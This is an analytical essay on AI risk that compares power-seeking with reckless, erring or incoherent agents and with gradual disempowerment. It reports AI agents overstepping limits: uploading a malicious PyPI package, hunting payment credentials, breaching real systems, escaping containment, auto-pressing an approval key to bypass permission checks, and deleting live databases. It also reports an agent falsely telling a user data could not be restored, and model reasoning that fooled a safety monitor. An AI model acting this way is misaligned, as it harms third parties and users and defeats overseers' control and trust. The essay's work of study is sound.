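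A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four incidents in its own hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so the model tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

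This is instrumental convergence at a very small scale. Someone who knew that money and accounts help with almost any task could have guessed that an agent struggling to find a flag might go after them, even though nothing about the task itself suggests seeking a phone number. In 2023, Hadshar couldn't find a case of this kind, with a real system, real targets and no prompt asking for resources.

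In the same episode, the agent had little interest in money itself. It looked for enough to pay for a phone number, and once it had a free email address, it could continue without the money or the number. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

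The other models in these incidents were easier to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model broke into several accounts and stopped as soon as it realized that they were real, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept going. In some cases the models had tried to abandon the task. An agent that wanted power for later use would have little reason to quit while it had access to other people's systems.

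OpenAI and Meta also had incidents. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on how the cases differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas earlier tests at Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence of power-seeking among these because the agents had to gain access themselves.

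Even then, whether an agent sought the access as a form of power depends on what it does next. An agent that looks up an answer and goes back to work is completing a task, but one that copies files out or sets up a way to get back in later looks much more like what Carlsmith fears.

### A test for accumulation

In most of these cases, the agents took something they needed for the next step, so the cases can't show whether an agent would take power it had no immediate use for. An experiment could test this by giving an agent a task that requires one online account, making it easy to create 20, and counting how many it creates.

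An agent whose only goal is to finish the task should create one account, or a few if some get blocked, and stop using them when the task ends. An agent that seeks power as a means should create extra accounts whenever doing so is easy, and more of them when it doesn't know what it will have to do next. The researchers could then ask the agent to hand the accounts over. If it gave up some and hid others after the task was complete, the goal of finishing the task couldn't explain that. To address the possibility that the agent is imitating stories about hackers, rogue machines or threats of shutdown, they could run the test in a setting that has none of these, such as booking meeting rooms.

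The test would work best on agents with goals that last beyond one task. An agent that exists only until it finds a flag has no later use for power, which is why Carlsmith's motivation conditions include a long enough time horizon. Nearly all the agents in these incidents had similarly short-lived goals, so their failure to accumulate power is weak evidence about how an agent running a business for a year would behave.

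In May 2026, METR stated that companies had reported no clear evidence of such behavior. Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents after that statement. Nothing they found shows an agent seeking long-term power, but it is harder to judge whether any agent tried to undermine human control. Mythos 5 deceived the outsiders who were reviewing its code and stood in its way, but it made no similar effort to deceive the people running the test.

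### Lower rates in newer models

Newer Claude models behave much better in tests like these, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about how reassuring that is. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. Models increasingly suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be of how they will behave elsewhere. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, while the later Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it far more often.

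The rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1% of AISI's challenges. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Both results were a large improvement on Mythos 5. In Anthropic's test, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these runs may overstate the harm they would do to real people.

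Anthropic also gave models tasks they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. These tasks come closer to testing for power-seeking, because they show whether a model will take access it wasn't given. Mythos 5 was again the most likely to do this, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did it less often.

The newer models took access less often, even though they needed it just as much to finish the task, which suggests that usefulness alone does not determine whether models take it. This is some evidence that training can lead models not to take power that would be useful to them, at least where they might expect someone to be watching.

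## Could reckless or incompetent AI agents be as dangerous?

The agents in the 2026 incidents stole credentials, attacked strangers' computers and lied, but investigators found no sign that they had any goal beyond finishing a task. On a rival view of AI risk, the most likely disasters will resemble these incidents, with systems doing great damage without trying to gain or keep control of anything.

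Such systems can fail in three ways. Suppose operators ask the grid system to get electricity to a hospital in town B before its generators run out of fuel.

- A reckless agent knows that the extra load will burn out a line and black out three other towns. It uses the line anyway, because its task is to supply the hospital.
- An erring agent would protect the other towns if it could, but it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
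- An incoherent agent connects the line, disconnects it, and starts tidying up last year's weather records. If the operators ran it again from the same starting point, it would do something else.

All three kinds of agent may cause the same blackout, but the remedies differ. A reckless agent has flawed objectives, so it counts as misaligned, and making it more capable only makes it better at finishing the task. An erring agent lacks information or skill, which Carlsmith doesn't count as misalignment, and greater capability should help. An incoherent agent hardly has an objective that could be right or wrong, and researchers disagree about whether greater capability would make it more consistent.

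### Measuring incoherence

People who fear a paperclip maximizer usually assume that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", meaning it would single-mindedly pursue one goal. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and are still "a hot mess". He had one group of people rank AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. Those that seemed smarter to one group tended to seem less coherent to the other.

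A survey like this records only impressions, so he and several colleagues went on to measure how AI models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, so it captures the mistake that the model makes every time. Variance is the scatter of results around that average, so it captures mistakes that change from run to run. When a task has a numerical answer, the two parts add up exactly:

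average squared error = bias² + variance

The study measures incoherence as variance divided by total error. This ratio is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two systems each decide how many megawatts to send to a town. One always sends 10 too many, while the other is equally likely to send 10 too many or 10 too few. The table adds a third system that falls between them.

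| System | Error in megawatts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +10 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Erratic | +10 or −10, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Mixed | +14 or −2, equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

All three have the same total error, but they need different repairs. An engineer who notices the steady system's error can remove it by subtracting 10 from every decision. No fixed adjustment helps the erratic system, but averaging four of its decisions would cut its variance from 100 to 25 if the errors were independent. Averaging would not reduce the steady system's error.

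### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge questions, real programming problems and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for programming they compared which automated tests each attempt passed.

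Models made more incoherent errors on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of this, because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared each model's different answers to the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than its median on that question, its errors were considerably more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. On the programming tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

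Instructing models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger reasoning budget helps models notice and correct their errors. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Agents often can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

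The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were less coherent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

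Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal it was not trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers make an exception for badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, as they did in the boat race, a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more reliably. The researchers worry that this kind of bias would account for most of the remaining errors as other kinds disappeared. Their results are therefore little reason to worry less about faulty goals that training rewards, which are a large part of what worries Carlsmith.

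### Do test errors reveal goals?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study's measure of incoherence is quite different from the ordinary meaning of the word. It measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's squared bias from 100 to 1 and its variance from 100 to 9. Its total error falls from 200 to 10 and it behaves more consistently, but its incoherence score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A superintelligent system that almost never failed could score close to 1.

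The post also disputes the emphasis on larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary, and now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

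A commenter on the post seems too dismissive in calling even the effect of longer tasks obvious. The commenter's reason was that everyone makes more mistakes on harder problems, but the comparison of long and short answers to the same question held difficulty fixed, and accuracy barely changed.

It is less clear what this reveals about goals. A wrong answer in chemistry usually reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a harmful goal. A deceptive system would try to do well on tests, so its few errors there might be random. One of the researchers replied that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. But the measurements would detect this bias only if the system pursued that outcome during the test, which a deceptive system has good reason to avoid.

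The study is still somewhat relevant. Another commenter argued that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, because it could work out how to achieve that goal. Scattered errors are therefore a reason to doubt that training tends to produce such systems. The same commenter thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak".

The study used models that were current in the summer of 2025, and newer ones work alone for much longer. The most serious known failures of these newer models don't all look incoherent. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one hacking test, and Mythos 5 was just as consistent when AISI replayed its attack on a software project. The internal Anthropic model that stopped its attack once but continued in most reruns was more erratic. Anthropic found the original runs by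 searching for attacks, so they don't show how often similar runs ended harmlessly. Still, each of those runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work toward a single flag, which is hard to describe as incoherent.

### Agents that destroyed data

Outside tests, some of the clearest harm from AI agents has come from ordinary computer work. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

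Similar reports followed in 2026. In April, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The Russian headline quotes the agent's admission that it was to blame. Backups recovered only part of the data.

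In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and months of work disappeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. In another case, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files in under two minutes (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

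News reports like these are often based on the account of the person who lost the data, and they don't show how common such losses are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how often agents cause damage unless it were compared with the enormous number of tasks they complete without incident.

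These cases are different kinds of failure. Opus 5 seems to have made a mistake, because it would have had no reason to delete the data if it had known which database it was using. The Replit agent acted against an explicit instruction, which suggests recklessness, although it may have lost track of the instruction. Opus 4.7 was more clearly reckless in Anthropic's tests, where it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from a company it knew was real.

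### How developers classify recklessness

In July 2026, Anthropic described its test incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. It reclassified the behavior as misalignment after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. Anthropic writes that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

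Google DeepMind's definitions lead to a similar classification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) classifies a harm as misalignment if the AI system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't know its actions would cause it. The paper uses "know" broadly enough to include biases that a model has learned but can't put into words. So a reckless agent is misaligned under this definition, and an agent that talks itself into believing that a real target is simulated probably is too.

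The boundary matters because a task can influence which errors an agent makes. An agent that just reads evidence badly should mistake simulations for reality as well as reality for simulations, but Mythos 5's errors favored continuing the attack. In Anthropic's tests, its reasoning led an automated monitor to conclude that the targets weren't real, so the monitor would have missed the incident.

Anthropic's reports on new models describe milder versions of this conduct. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of the model tried to start a second agent without permission checks. When the software blocked this, the model started the agent with the checks in place and wrote a script that pressed the approval key automatically. During training, the model also sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made a task easier. It attempted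 this in about 0.05% of episodes, and in every case Anthropic observed, it used the access only to complete the task.

Other behavior described in the same card looks more like error or incoherence. For example, the model retried failed actions hundreds of times and entered placeholder data into what seemed to be live systems. Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals and called the model's average behavior exceptionally well aligned. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in service of a user's goals.

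### When people have already delegated great power

The destroyed databases partly support Carlsmith's claim that existing power limits the harm from systems that don't seek more, since the agents erased only what they could already reach. But his argument also relies on people stepping in, and a deletion that takes nine seconds is over before anyone can, so correction in these cases could only prevent later losses.

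An AI agent's existing power is a useful limit on the harm it can do only while that power is small. If a military let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, one false alarm could kill millions of people without the system gaining any more power. A system that controlled a continent's electrical grid could cut off water pumps, hospitals and communications with one bad decision, and the damage would be harder to repair because the repair crews would need some of the same electricity.

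In finance, agents that each pose a limited risk can cause large losses together. An agent that manages one fund can lose only that fund's money, but if a thousand funds use the same model and it misreads a headline as news of a bank failure, they may all sell at once. Falling prices then give other traders a reason to sell. Each fund may have set a sensible limit for its own agent, but nobody has set a limit for the thousand agents combined.

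The difference between bias and variance matters most when many copies of a system are in use. Suppose 100 towns each use a copy of the steady system from the table. Together they draw 1,000 megawatts too much, which might overload the network. If they use copies of the erratic system instead and the errors are independent, most of the errors cancel out and the total is typically wrong by about 100 megawatts, even though the average size of the error per town is the same. So even among systems that don't seek power, the total error grows fastest with the number of copies when the mistakes are consistent.

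Rare behavior can also occur many times a day when a model is widely used. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, ten million outputs a day could include up to a thousand attempts. Most would do little harm, and the attempts Anthropic detected were often ineffective. But a company that judged a model by a few thousand test runs might not see any attempts.

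Laboratories are the hardest case for Carlsmith's limit, because an accident there can grow by itself. Shah and colleagues give the example of mirror life, which is made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. If scientists hadn't already warned about the danger, an AI system doing biology might have developed such organisms without understanding it. The system would need only a laboratory and a mistaken belief about what it was making. The organism could then reproduce whether or not the system sought power, and shutting the system down wouldn't stop it.

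### Would ordinary safety engineering be enough?

Shah and colleagues deliberately leave mistakes out of their safety plan because they think a mistake alone is unlikely to do severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity. Testing and other standard practices have made severe harm from human error extremely rare. Where attackers are a concern, defenses have to withstand someone looking for weaknesses, so they should also withstand an agent that finds one by accident. Since mistakes come from missing ability or information, better AI systems should make fewer of them.

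They recommend three further precautions. Developers can keep AI systems out of situations where a few actions could do extreme harm, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Developers can have a separate system check each action before it takes effect. They can also expand use in stages, as self-driving car companies do, and fix problems while the stakes are still low.

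This is a good reply to the worry about erring agents. Engineers can test a system that isn't trying to pass, and what they learn from each failure helps them with the next one. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have saved most of the lost databases. The reply doesn't cover reckless agents, though, because Shah and colleagues classify harm that an agent causes knowingly as misalignment. A reckless agent may treat a safety check as one more obstacle, as the earlier version of Mythos Preview did when it automated its own approvals. Incoherent agents fall in between. Separate checks should catch many of their errors, but a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

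Shah and colleagues themselves name two exceptions: research that produces a harmful technology, such as mirror life, and military use, where competition could push people to deploy AI despite the risk. The same reasoning about competition applies well beyond the military, because every precaution they recommend takes time or means giving up opportunities. Suppose two trading firms use similar agents, and a safety check delays each trade by half a second. If one firm drops the check and wins most of the profitable trades, the other will be under pressure to drop it too, even if both would prefer that everyone used it. Grey and Segerie accordingly treat competition and accidents as factors that make other AI risks more likely and more severe.

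Current practice gives reasons for doubt even without a race. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four test incidents. It also ran a new 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later. Safety engineering is meant to prevent such lapses, and these happened at a company that puts unusual effort into safety.

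Greater reliability can also lead people to delegate higher-stakes work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of a hundred, so its owner gives it only work where a mistake costs $1,000. The expected loss is $10 per task. A later version fails once in a million tasks, and the owner lets it handle work where a failure costs $100 million. The expected loss rises to $100 per task, although the agent fails 10,000 times less often.

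*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme version of this point with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more than she would have been without it. Similarly, safety measures do harm if an AI system is sure to fail, its failure is worse the more powerful it is, and the measures delay its first failure until it is more powerful. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions don't fit error-prone agents very well. Such agents have already failed many times while less powerful, and people can use those failures to make later ones less likely or less damaging. The argument is stronger against measures that hide small failures without removing their cause.

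### Large disasters and permanent ones

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic, rather than existential, when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows for recovery. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. An AI accident could therefore be among the worst events in history without being existential.

The case for singling out power-seeking over recklessness depends largely on whether people could recover from the harm. An agent that crashes the financial system or blacks out a continent by mistake has no reason to stop people from rebuilding, whereas a power-seeking system would, because recovery would let people take power back from it. An accident would be permanent only if it killed nearly everyone or destroyed something that survivors could never replace. A self-spreading organism might do that, and perhaps a nuclear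 war, but most blackouts, market crashes and lost databases could not.

How much weight to give permanence depends partly on values. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI accident that kills 2% of the world's 8 billion people, and a 1% chance of a takeover that kills everyone. Each has an expected toll of 80 million deaths. Someone who counts only those deaths should worry about both equally, but someone who also cares about the generations that would never live after an extinction should worry far more about the takeover. These probabilities are invented, and a higher chance of accidents would change the first person's ranking much more easily than the second's.

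Of the three kinds of failure, recklessness comes closest to posing the same danger as power-seeking. An erring agent would stop if it understood what it was doing, and an incoherent one is unlikely to keep working against people for years. A reckless agent is competent and persistent, and it may seek power whenever its task calls for that, as Mythos 5 did when it looked for money to pay for a phone number. An equally reckless agent tasked with keeping a company profitable for ten years would have reasons to gather money and access throughout that time, and to treat anyone who tried to stop it as an obstacle.

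## Could people lose control without any AI system trying to take it?

Suppose the grid system has no flaw, supplies both towns and does whatever its operators ask. Because it is so reliable, they let it schedule repairs, then choose contractors, then set prices, and they stop training engineers who could run the grid without it. After 20 years they can still give it orders, but they no longer understand the grid well enough to know which orders to give. They delegated all of this power to the system, which never sought it.

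*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies, and that the loss could be permanent. The argument doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI abilities or coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. David Duvenaud, a co-author and former team lead at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that the risk is high. He thinks it would remain even if every AI system did what it was told. Grey and Segerie call dangers of this kind systemic risks and treat them separately from misalignment.

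Carlsmith's argument wouldn't cover such an outcome, even if nearly everyone permanently lost power, because no AI system would have sought it.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these institutions can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

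In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI systems could do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be little other work to move to. People would then lose wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce.

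Competition would speed this up, since a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Expectations could have a similar effect. A student who thinks AI will do a job in ten years has less reason to train for it, and an employer has less reason to pay for the training. Employers then have fewer skilled people to hire and more need for AI.

In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most cultural content, a harmful ideology might survive without healthy human communities.

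Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of culture that spreads through AI. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot came across a volatile character called Sydney and posted their conversations with it. Journalists wrote about Sydney, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People could then use a few lines of prompting to get models from other companies to behave like Sydney.

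States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats people badly enough risks an uprising that police or soldiers may refuse to put down, though automated police and soldiers might not refuse.

### A state that lives on automated firms

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, which get much of their income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. These states can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, but a state that drew its revenue from automated firms and automated its own work would need people much less.

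Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from people and 20 from automated firms. The firms ask for first claim on the region's electricity and water. Granting this would raise the tax they pay by 5% and lower the tax that people pay by 5%. The government would gain 1 unit and lose 4, so it has a financial reason to refuse. If the firms paid 80 units and people paid 20, the government would gain 4 units and lose 1 by granting the same request.

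Now suppose the firms pay 52 units and people pay 48, and the government grants one such request a year. After ten years the firms pay about 85 units and people pay about 29. Granting the first request raised revenue by 0.2 units, but granting the next would raise it by 2.8, so refusing would now cost the government 14 times as much. If the firms had started out paying 48 units, the government would have had a reason to refuse the first request.

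Real governments care about more than revenue, and voters can remove them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that changes in one part of society weaken the protections in others. Firms that grow richer can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Politicians may rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Better surveillance could let a state stop protests before they start.

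The obvious remedy is to tax the firms and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but their economic security would then depend on the state continuing to serve them even though it no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

If people lost control without any AI system trying to take it, they might still live comfortably, and even be richer than before, but have little say in what happens. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

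It is debatable whether the milder outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources toward what they value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares their view with three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024: AI systems exercising power over people, undermining people's ability to get what they want, and playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People living comfortably could avoid the first two forms but still face the third.

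### Three related accounts

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure slower than an AI takeover. It arises because trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade someone by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn to help that person work out what is true in the same way, because nobody can easily score the result.

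Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might start by preventing crime and end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the arrangement would become too complex for them to repair without AI systems that were themselves trained on something easy to measure. He calls this "going out with a whimper". People might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

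The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up.

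In his main story, companies adopt AI software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people many cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that the companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

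Critch tells several versions of this story, such as one where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or one where banks automate to avoid falling behind. They all end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Fixing or closing one company would therefore do little good, since others would take over its business.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper's accumulative scenario is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household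 devices, and governments watch nearly everyone.

| Account | What drives it | What is wrong with the AI systems | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Perhaps nothing, if each does what its users ask | People can't command resources or influence events |
| Christiano (first half) | Society pursues what it can measure | They pursue measurable substitutes for what people want | People can't change society's course |
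| Critch | Competition rewards faster production | Their objectives leave out people's long-term welfare | People run out of what they need to live |
| Kasirzadeh | Separate harms weaken society together | They fail in various ways, and people misuse them | A shock causes permanent collapse |

Whether a risk is decisive or accumulative doesn't determine whether it involves power-seeking. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows many separate acts of power-seeking to add up over time, and a sudden catastrophe doesn't require power-seeking. In another of Critch's stories, two countries set up systems that automatically retaliate against an attack, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

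The accounts also differ in how much they depend on faulty AI. Christiano wrote that his story describes what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if they succeeded at this, so their account is a stronger challenge to focusing on any kind of misaligned AI.

### Comparing a handover with a takeover

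Carlsmith singles out power-seeking partly because it is useful for many goals. People can also hand control to AI systems in pursuit of many goals, none of which has to be faulty. A hospital that wants to save patients, a company that wants profits and an army that wants to defend its country all have reasons to give more work to a system that does it better than people can. Better-behaved AI systems may speed up the handover, because people will trust them with more.

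The argument about delegation is in one way stronger than the argument about power-seeking AI, because delegation is usually legal and profitable, while an AI system that seizes power risks being caught. But Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking argument also applies here. Showing that delegation is useful for many goals doesn't show that people would delegate so much that they lost control of their future.

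The handover can also reinforce itself. In the tax example, each increase in the firms' share makes the next concession more attractive to the government, so no single system needs to plan its own expansion. Critch adds that competition can keep such a process going after people block one path. If one country tightens its rules, companies can move to another, and the stricter country may have to relax its rules or lose influence.

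The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes the risk worse. In their scenarios, societies slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, even though new technologies have often provoked conflict. In the tax example, people who lost their jobs might vote out the government after its second concession. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

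This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural result of current trends, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken as people lose economic and political influence. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether people object while they still have enough power to change it.

Resistance to correction is the hardest part of Carlsmith's case to reproduce without a power-seeking agent. An obedient AI system won't stop its operators from switching it off, but its owners might sue, its customers might protest, and politicians who depend on the tax revenue it generates might refuse to act. In one of Critch's stories, governments can't shut down the automated companies without civil war, because so many people depend on them for survival.

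On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano made a similar point about delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". Once that had happened, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would also oppose undoing it.

Human resistance to reversing a handover could be easier to detect, at least early on, than the AI resistance that worries Carlsmith. A company that lobbies against a law has interests that others can usually identify, and a government can compensate the company's workers or phase in the change. A misaligned system might pretend to have no objection until it was strong enough to win. But a handover could still be very hard to undo, partly because many of the people who opposed a reversal would have good reasons. If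 automated hospitals had saved their children, they wouldn't be wrong to defend those hospitals.

### Could people reverse course in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, is one of the fullest replies to Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson accepts that people could lose power without AI systems seeking it, but he finds this much less worrying than power-seeking AI or a coup by people who use AI. He guesses that humans losing all power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

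Davidson points out that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them.

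This is a reason to expect that some people would stay in control, but not that most would. If a small group kept all the power permanently, nearly everyone would still be disempowered. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise warn that perfectly aligned AI could give whoever controls it the means to dominate everyone else. Because that domination would result from human choices rather than the AI systems' goals, efforts to prevent power-seeking AI might do nothing to stop it.

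Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit also thinks that the heads of large institutions often serve those institutions more than they control them. An AI system that faithfully served a government might therefore leave the government's leaders approving decisions they had little part in making.

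Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the example looks more like a takeover followed by a series of surrenders. The example is still some evidence that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it doesn't show that people give up power without a fight.

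Davidson's best argument is probably that a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, and they could use obedient AI systems to help solve it. An attempted takeover, by contrast, may not become obvious until it is too late to respond. He concludes that much of the work on gradual loss can wait until people understand the problem better.

That works only if people notice while they can still act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control over military AI might go undetected until people have given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, as well as the complexity of new laws. The government in the tax example could publish the share of its revenue that comes from people and set a limit well before that share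 fell to half.

Such a limit would be harder to keep than to set. Kulveit and colleagues admit that restricting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, and that the more valuable those benefits are, the greater the incentive to get around the rules. A country that kept its limit might also fall behind one that didn't. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps unless countries reach an international agreement.

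AI advisers could help only if people used them well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines a system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as its user stops questioning that advice. So if testers find no single answer very harmful before release, they still learn little about how much influence the system will have later.

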